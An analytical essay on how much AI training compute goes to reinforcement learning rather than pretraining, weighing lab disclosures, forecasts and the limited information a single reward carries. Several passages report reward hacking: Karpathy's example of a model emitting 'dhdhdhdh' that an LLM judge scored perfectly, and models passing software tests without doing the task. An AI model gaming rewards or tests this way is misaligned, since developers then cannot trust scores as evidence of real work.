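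| Model | Source | Figure | What it counts | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours | SFT and RL | Under 0.2% of chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI | About 20% of the base model's pretraining | RL only (outside estimate) | About 17% |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI, as reported by Epoch AI | 10 times as much as o1 | Probably RL only | Unknown |
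| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Kourabi and Patel | Probably under 5% of pretraining compute | All post-training (outside estimate) | Under 5% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | RL "at pretraining scale" | RL only, unit not stated | About half, if the two were equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Over 10% of pretraining cost | "Post-training" in one passage, "RL training" in another | Over 9%, if it counts only RL |
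| Qwen models, January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel | About 5% of pretraining compute | All post-training (outside estimate) | Under 5% |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Cursor | More than the base model's pretraining | All post-training | Over half, if nearly all of it was RL |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Cursor | 85% of total compute | All further training on another company's model | Unknown, but under 85% |

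The figure for o3 shows how fast RL compute grew, but not how much was used. It comes from a chart that OpenAI showed at o3's launch, which plots scores on the AIME mathematics exam against training compute. Epoch AI infers that the chart counts only RL compute, because an early version of o1 scores around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if pretraining were included. OpenAI had not said how much RL compute o1 used, so ten times that amount could still have been a small part of o3's training.

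Grok 4 comes closest to confirming the forecast at a company that also pretrains its own large models. xAI says it ran RL at pretraining scale on its 200,000-chip cluster, with over ten times the compute of earlier RL. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* includes a report of a tenfold increase over Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported equal spending on pretraining and RL, which it called a first in the industry.

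If both reports are right, and xAI pretrained the two models with similar amounts of compute, Grok 3's RL used only about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. But xAI's written announcement contains no ratio or FLOP count, and "at pretraining scale" could mean anything from half as much compute as pretraining to twice as much. R&D World reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival. Ba could only have estimated this, since most rivals had not published their figures.

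Much of the apparent rise in DeepSeek's share, from under 0.2% to over 9% in a year, may reflect how the compute was counted. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 models, and the 5,000 chip-hours do not appear to include the RL that produced that ability. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, R1's RL had already used about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining. The later figure of "over 10%" is a minimum, so DeepSeek's RL share could have risen or fallen over 2025.

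DeepSeek also does not explain whether V3.2's budget covers its specialist models. It trained a separate model with large-scale RL for each of six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used these models to generate training data for the final model. DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as the RL budget grew. It also lists too little post-training compute among the main reasons that open models lag behind closed ones.

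### Why Cursor's share is so high

Cursor's figures are the highest because it began with models that were already pretrained. For Composer 1.5, it scaled RL 20-fold on the same base model as Composer 1, and says that post-training used more compute than that model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, it used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributes 7.5% of the total compute to Kimi K2, another 7.5% to K2.5, and 85% to Cursor's own training.

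Some of that was not RL, because Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports this step, but Cursor doesn't say how it split its compute between the two. RL would have to account for at least 59% of Cursor's part to make up more than half of the total. RL may well have been the larger part, since Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, but we can't tell from the number of tasks how much compute RL used.

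Cursor also differs from labs that pretrain their own models, because a company that can download a strong base model can put nearly all its money into later training. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. RL's share of compute could fall even if Cursor does far more RL, because the partners also have to pay for pretraining.

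### Models with little RL of their own

A company can also build a strong reasoning model with very little RL if another company has already done the RL. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%. Both models first learned from written solutions, many of them generated by another company's reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft). If most companies copy the leaders this way, RL could take a small share of the typical model's training compute even if it takes most of the compute at the leading labs.

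RL's share of training compute has become hard to define, as DeepSeek's next model shows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again describes training specialist models with SFT and RL, but now combining them through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own text, as in RL, but learns by matching the specialists' token probabilities instead of by earning rewards. V4's RL share could change considerably depending on whether this last stage counts as RL.

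*DeepSeek V4*, an independent comparison of DeepSeek's models, lists V4's post-training compute as unspecified. It gives 33 trillion pretraining tokens for the larger V4 model, up from 14.8 trillion for V3. If each token took as much compute as before, DeepSeek would have had to more than double its RL compute to keep RL's share constant.

None of these figures covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3, so they don't show how much of the strongest current models' training is RL. The most recent figure, for Composer 2.5, is a poor guide because Cursor did not have to pretrain that model.

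Epoch AI's projection has therefore held for some developers at most. By early 2026, RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute at xAI, if the two stages of Grok 4 were really equal, and it had probably done so at Cursor. Kourabi and Patel estimate that RL used far less compute than pretraining in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models. They say that Google spent more on post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other labs.

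There is good evidence that demand for RL tasks has risen quickly. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane, a product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Rane says that more than half of Scale's training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He was describing Scale's own projects, not how AI companies divide their compute. Companies hire Scale for demonstrations, tasks and grading but need few contractors for pretraining, so pretraining could use most of a company's compute and hardly appear in Scale's work.

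### Compute outside the final run

Most of these shares describe the training that produced one released model, but companies use far more compute for research than for these final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that goes to final runs at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

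Z.ai and MiniMax had disclosed their research spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOPs used for each released model, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed a company typically achieves, and the rental price. The results are uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. Chips also often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs than of the spending measured here.

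This means any claim about RL's share of a company's compute could be far off. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research compute, including $10 million on a final run split equally between pretraining and RL. If the other $90 million goes entirely to pretraining experiments, RL takes 5% of the budget. If it all goes to RL experiments, RL takes 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but knowing that the final run was split equally does little to narrow the range. Epoch AI points out that labs may have to run many RL experiments in parallel to find out which problems and reward models work.

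Some compute also doesn't fit neatly into either category. When a lab reuses old rollouts in mid-training, it could count the compute used to generate them as part of either the original RL run or mid-training.

Reusing a base model also makes RL's share of a company's training spending larger than its share for any one model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining a base model, and then $40 million on a separate RL run for each of three releases. RL accounts for 29% of the cost of training each release, counting the base model in full each time. But the company pays for the base model only once, so it spends $120 million on RL and $100 million on pretraining in total. If OpenAI did build o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, it could have spent more on RL than on pretraining before RL took up most of the compute behind any one of those models.

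## The case that RL's share will level off

RL compute could grow tenfold every few months because it began as a tiny part of the training budget. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this small starting share is also the only reason scaling RL was so worthwhile.

### The end of cheap RL

In the first version of his essay *How well does RL scale*, published on 20 October 2025, Ord allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a tenfold increase in RL. By November he allowed for "another jump or two", from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that, he predicts, scaling RL will no longer be cheap, because once RL costs as much as pretraining, further growth multiplies almost the total cost of training. He also estimates that a tenfold increase in RL improves performance far less than a tenfold increase in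 pretraining or inference. That leaves inference scaling, in which the trained model does more computing on each task.

Ord does not expect labs to stop doing RL, but he thinks most of its benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In the discussion under the first version, he estimated what this would mean for consumers, many of whom pay about $1 a day. If a large step in capability took a thousand times as much inference, the same use would cost about $1,000 a day. Ord doubts that most people would pay more than $10 a day in the near future. At that price, a company could give each query ten times as much inference, but to go further it would have to wait for the price of computing to fall, which he estimates it does roughly threefold a year.

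One commenter replied that people will pay more because RL lets models do longer and more valuable jobs. That seems right for some customers. A company might pay $1,000 for a repair that would take an engineer a week, though few people would pay that much for help with a holiday itinerary. The commenter also expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one. Ord answered that they both thought RL mattered largely because it makes longer reasoning useful. He also conceded that he had worded one sentence more strongly than he intended. In October he had written that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and in November he changed this to "may be losing".

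His pessimism depends partly on pretraining having stalled too. If larger pretraining runs are still worth their cost, a lab that runs out of cheap RL can go back to them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to a similar chart from OpenAI that goes back to GPT-3.5. The loss falls in both charts, so pretraining has clearly kept improving. But better data and algorithms can also lower the loss, so the charts don't show that larger runs are still worth their cost.

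To refute Ord, a lab would have to scale up RL by well over another factor of 100 and still get large gains without longer reasoning. Higher benchmark scores since GPT-5 don't refute him, because he expected inference to keep raising scores. Testing his view requires knowing how models score at a fixed number of reasoning tokens and how much RL each one received, but labs rarely publish the amount of RL.

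Even if Ord is right, RL could end up with most of the training compute. If a lab began with equal compute for pre-training and RL, then did ten times as much RL on a base model of the same size, RL would make up 91% of the total. RL's share would shrink only if the total also included inference, the compute customers use, because on Ord's numbers a company that increased RL a hundredfold should increase inference ten-thousandfold.

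### Why both stages might last

Another commenter under the essay predicted that pretraining and RL would each keep a substantial share, but began the argument with a reason to expect the opposite. If the returns to the two stages scale differently, the best ratio between them changes with the compute budget, and a large enough budget should go almost entirely to one of them.

Suppose a lab starts with equal amounts of RL and pretraining, and the best use of a larger budget is to raise RL tenfold for every hundredfold increase in pretraining. RL's share falls from 50% to 9% after the first such increase and to 1% after the second. RL's share did not fall this way in the previous section's simple model, because a tenfold increase in either stage always added the same number of points.

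Poor returns to RL don't by themselves imply that RL will get a small share of training compute. If pretraining and RL are two ways of getting the same skill, compute should move to whichever has better returns. But if a model needs both, developers may have to put more and more compute into the stage with worse returns to keep it from holding the model back.

The commenter expected the shift in compute between pretraining and RL to stop well short of either extreme, at least for total training budgets between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP. Each stage would get at least 10 to 30% as long as both could use more compute, because each teaches things that the other can't. Even if RL should get only 5% of the compute for skills that either stage can teach, it might still get 70% overall, because labs would keep adding environments for skills that pretraining on ordinary text doesn't teach. The commenter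 also expected natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, which would push more compute towards RL.

Others who have worked on these models also say that pretraining and RL do different things. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses the information in text, and that RL then teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, learned how much RL depends on pretraining from Universe, an early project there that he described in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His agent was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but because it wasn't built on a language model, it earned too few rewards to learn from.

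This is good evidence that labs need both stages, but it gives little indication of how much compute each needs. The floor of 10 to 30% is a guess, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models were already below it if Kourabi and Patel's estimates are right. The forecast would be refuted if a lab trained a leading model within that range of budgets and gave either stage less than a tenth of the compute, or if the superlearner from Silver's company worked without any pretraining. The forecast is compatible with RL taking most of the compute, since a floor of 10% for pretraining leaves up to 90% for RL.

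### Learning on the job

In June 2026, Dwarkesh predicted that the next big breakthrough would be AI systems that learn from their work after release. He doubts that the labs' bet on millions of checkable tasks will produce a system that can build a business, win court cases or get a candidate elected. A lab can give a thousand copies of a model the same broken software repository, but it can't rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it. The results of such work may also take years, and they depend on customers, judges or voters whom the lab can't reproduce in a data centre.

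People can learn a job from few examples, even when the only way to practice is to do the job itself. Dwarkesh argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, while a pretrained model still needs a great deal of data for each new skill. A lab can make up for this with more practice when practice is inexpensive and repeatable. When a model can only practice on the job, it has to learn more from each attempt.

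Skills from the simulators might still carry over, but Dwarkesh takes a remark by Dario Amodei as a sign that transfer is limited. Amodei told him that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Dwarkesh infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about context length and a lab can train on longer contexts.

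His argument about unused data is stronger. He says that 30 to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. Yet the lab could use it to learn what happens inside the organisations that use the model, what they want from it and which mistakes it makes there. Suppose an accounting agent keeps misreading one company's invoices, and the staff keep correcting it. The next version needs those corrections, but they usually help only that company, and only while they stay in the agent's context or notes.

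Dwarkesh Patel gives two reasons not to just make the context longer, the first of which is memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context in a KV cache. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel put this at about 320 kilobytes per token for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an older open model. At 40,000 tokens a day, six months of work would fill about 2.3 terabytes, roughly 16 times as much as the model's weights at two bytes each. Every user with a different job would need a separate cache.

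Better hardware and model designs could weaken this objection. The commenter who proposed the 10 to 30% floor calculated that, at the same daily rate, three years of experience would come to 44 million tokens. New servers with 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory allow much longer contexts, and RL might teach models to use them well. If so, labs might not need a new way to update the weights.

Dwarkesh's second reason would still apply. People compress their experience as they learn, and he thinks this helps them to generalise. After six months, a purchasing manager has forgotten most of the emails but knows which supplier is usually late. A model with a perfect record of the emails has to work this out again, or rely on notes that someone thought to make. Lessons stored in the weights can also help every user of the model, rather than only the user whose context contains them.

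Dwarkesh rejects the kind of RL that most labs now do, but like Silver and Sutton, he wants agents to learn from long streams of real experience. He is even closer to Sutton's later view that learning has to change the weights. His forecast therefore counts against RL in simulators, but not necessarily against RL in general. If an agent received rewards for the results of its work and updated its weights accordingly, most people would call that RL, and RL's share of training compute could rise.

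Some researchers are more optimistic about simulators than he is. In a September 2026 discussion hosted by Dwarkesh, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that a lasting gap between training environments and the real world was unlikely, because RL already generalises in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, was more cautious. He said that each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might continue.

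Another reply, from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, is that AI systems could become good enough at AI research to invent an algorithm that learns from far less data. This might make the shortage of real-world data temporary. But much of Dwarkesh's point would still hold, because the new algorithm would be doing what today's RL can't.

Dwarkesh would be wrong if a model could run businesses or campaigns as well as experienced people, having practised only in replayable environments and with its weights fixed after release. One success wouldn't be enough to show this, since many businesses succeed by luck.

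### Karpathy's quarrel with RL

Karpathy has criticised RL more bluntly than any of these forecasters. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports a 2025 post in which he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and doubted that they suit intellectual problem solving. In October 2025 he told Patel that "Reinforcement learning is terrible", but that earlier methods were much worse because they only imitated people. He credited RL with finding solutions that a person might never come up with.

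Karpathy's main complaint is that RL reinforces the wrong leads in a successful attempt along with the useful steps. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", since a long attempt yields one number at the end. A person wouldn't make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and would think afterwards about which steps had helped. He believes people use RL mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for problem solving.

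The obvious remedy is to score each step, and labs often use another language model as the judge. Karpathy objected that a model trained this way will find nonsense that the judge scores highly. In one run he described, a model's scores on math problems suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had never encountered in training and gave full marks. A lab can add that string to the judge's training data, but the new judge will overrate other nonsense. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He also thought language models needed perhaps three to five new algorithmic ideas, including some way for a model to review its own work.

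Karpathy has since become more positive. His December 2025 review called verifiable rewards "objective (non-gameable)" and said that this allowed much longer training. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because checking a mathematics solution against a known answer is much harder to game than a language model acting as judge. "Non-gameable" is still too strong for software tests, which a model can sometimes pass without completing the task.

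Karpathy's view changed more clearly in April 2026. In an AI-edited transcript that he posted in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he said that RL "fundamentally works" where a developer can check the results, and that almost everything can become checkable to some extent. Six months earlier, he had said that models would almost certainly learn to fool language-model judges, but he now thought a council of them could give reasonable results even for writing. He still found that models wrote bloated code and couldn't simplify a small program as far as he wanted, and he suggested that labs had no good reward for taste.

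Karpathy's opinion of coding agents had changed even faster. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him calling their work "slop" in October 2025 and saying in late December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, and *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he is building a team there that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Better agents and more checkable tasks answer his doubts about whether RL is useful, but not his complaint about how it assigns credit, since a model can improve a great deal even with so little feedback per attempt if a lab pays for enough attempts.

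## How much a model learns from each attempt

Karpathy objects that a long attempt gives the model only one number to learn from. Ord quantifies the same problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the AI governance group Oxford AIGI. He estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining.

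If a model assigns probability p to an event and the event happens, the model learns −log₂(p) bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about ten. This is the same formula as the pretraining loss, with logarithms to base 2.

### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn at most that much from each token of text. A model that knows only how common each token is can learn about 11 bits. Once it can also use the context, the next token is rarely very surprising, so there is less to learn from it. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

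In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so it learned less than 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits. Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour and a half needs about a million tokens, which would make the difference a factor of three million. The factor would be only 1,000 if rollouts were a few hundred tokens long.

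RL's returns could shrink faster than pretraining's if its handicap grows. A constant handicap would make RL require more compute but wouldn't by itself have this effect. R1-Zero's rollouts lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, so the most it could learn per token fell about 18-fold. How steeply returns fall in practice has to be measured.

### Why the pass rate matters

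One bit per rollout is the best case. In a November 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel pointed out that the result of an attempt is informative only if it was in doubt. If a model passes with probability p, a pass is worth −log₂(p) bits and a fail −log₂(1 − p), so the average is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 2%, a pass provides 5.6 bits of information, but 98 attempts in 100 fail and each failure provides only 0.03 bits, so the average is 0.14 bits per attempt. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a pass and a fail, which GRPO needs in order to have something to compare.

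| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 7 | 15% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 7 | 15% |

This is why a better base model makes RL more informative. Suppose one base model fixes the leap-year bug once in 1,000 attempts and a stronger one fixes it once in 50. The same number of rollouts gives the stronger model about 12 times as much information. A lab that wants more from its RL may therefore do best to invest in pretraining first, which would weaken the case that RL will displace pretraining. Letting the model think for longer also raises the pass rate, but it makes each rollout longer.

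The table is symmetrical, so a model that has nearly mastered its tasks learns as little as one that nearly always fails. Patel thinks this explains why self-play has worked so well in games, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

His comparison with supervised learning seemed to show that RL supplies more information at pass rates above 50%, but readers who commented on the post showed that this is impossible. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. On average, seeing the right token provides 1.49 bits of information, while guessing one and learning only whether it was right provides 0.91 bits.

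Readers also questioned Patel's logarithmic chart, in which the range where RL is informative appears as a small part at the end of training. Patel assumed that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute, so most of the compute goes into raising it from one in 100,000 to one in 100. If each additional unit of compute instead cuts the error rate by a constant factor, the model spends far more of its training in the informative range. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the task, but the formula holds under both.

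Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested whether steering tasks towards a 50% pass rate speeds up training. When only one or two of eight attempts at a software task passed, the researchers replayed the opening steps of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. When six or seven passed, they replayed the opening steps of a failed attempt. A controller adjusted how much to replay, and the model learned only from what it wrote after the replayed steps.

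On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues, a model with 14 billion weights matched the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. A model with 32 billion weights took 173 hours instead of 268. Some of the saving came from not having to generate the replayed steps. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, helping the model only on hard tasks sped up training by just 13%, while also making easy tasks harder sped it up by 92%, which fits the symmetry of the formula. But even perfect steering can't yield more than one bit per rollout, so it does little to close a gap of 30,000.

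### Which step earned the reward

Even with a full bit of information, the model still has to work out what it did right, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 56 methods for dealing with this problem, describes how it gets worse as tasks get longer. A simple mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while agents in one set of software tasks averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one fatal mistake on turn 3 but does everything else well, GRPO penalises all 64 turns equally.

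Long rollouts also make the updates noisier. The update from a rollout is a sum with one term per token, all multiplied by the same score. If the terms vary independently, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T. If the terms are positively correlated, each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens also adds to the variance, which can then grow with T², so the update from a rollout ten times as long could have a hundred times the variance.

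In principle, a lab could measure how much a single step helped by restoring everything to the moment before it, finishing the task many times with that step and many times with an alternative, and comparing the pass rates. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate if the two sets of runs match in every other respect. But the 64-turn agent would need 64 such experiments, each with many partial rollouts. Reading the log afterwards takes less compute but is less reliable. Zhang constructs a case in which the same log is consistent with a step that helped and with one that hurt, because the log omits a condition that affected the choice of step.

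### What tree search gave AlphaGo

Go seems to have the same problem, since a game of 200 moves ends in one result, but AlphaGo Zero largely avoided it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation followed promising moves to a position the search had not yet examined, and the network estimated who was winning there. The search tried moves more often if they led to good positions, and the program converted the number of times it had tried each move into a probability π for that move.

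These probabilities were usually better than the network's own first guess, p, so they could serve as its teacher. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, and the sum runs over the possible moves a. The second term is the pretraining loss with the search's probabilities in place of the actual next token. The network therefore had a target for every move, win or lose. The search was a strong teacher, too: the fully trained network rated 3,055 Elo when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched.

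The result of the game still mattered. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that the target for each move is available as soon as the search ends, but the target for v is available only after the game ends. The search relies on v, so errors in v make it less accurate.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, tried training without move-by-move targets. He discussed the project in *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In one version, he kept the search for choosing moves but trained the network only to copy the moves from games it won. According to Patel's flashcards for the episode, this version stalled at a win rate of about 50% against KataGo, a strong open-source program. In 100 games between equal players, perhaps one is decided by a better move and the rest by luck. The network then has to learn from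 that one move while also being trained on about 30,000 moves that made no difference.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero show that a program can surpass human play by learning from experience, but they are weaker evidence for RL on language models than they first appear. Each game gave them hundreds of training targets, while most RL on language models provides one per rollout. Their method is also hard to apply to language models. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model has about 100,000 tokens at every position, and it is much harder to judge whether a half-finished software repair will succeed than to judge who is winning a half-finished game. Beren Millidge of Zyphra reports in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that older tools such as value functions do worse on language models than simple methods like GRPO.

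### Large gains from very few bits

Bits per token don't determine how fast a model improves, since RL provides very few and still works. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold over 5.3 million rollouts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that those rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from a dozen long novels.

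The estimate of how little information RL supplies seems to be right. Thinking Machines trained an eight-billion-weight model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. An adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, should have ample room for that much information. As predicted, an adapter with three million weights did as well as training the whole model.

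Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of a model with about 7.6 billion weights. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The starting figure is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88%. But the average over six mathematics tests also rose, from 40% to 50%, and full training reached only 55%. Pretraining may have included similar problems, in which case 26 bytes could be enough to bring out abilities the model already had.

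Millidge, who at first found Ord's reasoning persuasive, now thinks that RL can achieve so much with few bits because those bits are relevant to the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting the next token has nothing to do with any particular task. In the leap-year example, supervised training on a successful repair also teaches the model to reproduce the variable names and the wording of the comments. A test result carries one bit, which indicates whether the repair works. Millidge points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts does worse than RL, even though imitation gives it a target at every token. He calls his explanation speculative, but it fits Morris and colleagues' results well.

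A simpler example also shows that a few bits of information can produce a large gain in skill. Suppose a lab trains eight versions of a model, finds that one scores 60% on a test and the rest score 30%, and keeps the best. Its score is double that of the others, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among eight fixed candidates conveys at most log₂(8) = 3 bits about the test's answers.

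Ord anticipated part of this. He warned that his figures are upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that knowing whether you succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He expects RL to make models very good at what they practise, but to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger GPT model. As a precedent, he cites DeepMind's Atari programs, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

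That conclusion holds up better against the objections than the idea that RL must be weak. Millidge agrees that RL improves the rewarded tasks and does little for others, and that it can't supply the enormous number of bits needed to learn a language from scratch. He says this is why labs put so much work into mid-training, which brings the model close enough to the desired behaviour that only a small, precise change is still needed. Patel adds that a shortcut and a sound general method earn the same reward if both pass, and the model is more likely to stumble on the shortcut. These limits don't necessarily reduce RL's share of compute, since labs can train models one field at a time.

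### Getting more out of an attempt

A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit, but developers can replace it with a more detailed one. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 can convey up to log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares this with a teacher that gives feedback on every token, which could convey about 17,600 bits over a response of 1,024 tokens. That figure is a maximum, and the feedback may contain almost no useful information.

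Process rewards, which Karpathy criticised as easy to game, can credit a rollout for a good start even when its final answer is wrong. There is no simple figure for how much such methods help in general. Zhang declined to rank them because the experiments differ too much in baselines, budgets and reporting.

Cursor used a more targeted kind of feedback for Composer 2.5. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and still finishes the task after hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to give the improved probabilities without the hint. Cursor doesn't report scores with and without this technique, so its contribution to the finished model is unknown.

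Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, measured the effect of a closely related method, a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. The model attempts a task and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its attempt with the feedback in view, and each token gets the advantage

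log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

If the model gave a faulty line's first token a probability of 0.6 before seeing the error message and 0.06 afterwards, the advantage is −2.3. A token unrelated to the error message keeps about the same probability, so its advantage is near zero. Computing these advantages requires a second pass over the existing text but no extra rollouts.

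On competitive programming problems, a model with eight billion weights reached 48.8% this way and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the environment returned only a score, the team used a successful attempt at the same question as feedback for failed ones, and the average over science and tool-use tests was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO was still ahead on a few of those tests, including biology, after five hours. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the model, presumably because a weak model can't interpret error messages well.

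Unlike GRPO, the method also lets a model learn before its first success. On very hard problems, where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct one, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

These gains are two to four times, while the theoretical gap is a factor of thousands or more. Much of that gap consists of information that would not be useful to the model, so leaving it open is less of a loss than its size implies. Needing a quarter as many attempts also matters a great deal to a lab that spends most of its RL budget generating them.

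### People learn from far less

People learn from much less data than either kind of training uses. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all of the teenager's first 16 years count as practice.

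One objection is that evolution pretrained humans. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a very good learning procedure, but it can't have stored that much learned detail. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and touch, which might bring their total data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of that data and are no less intelligent.

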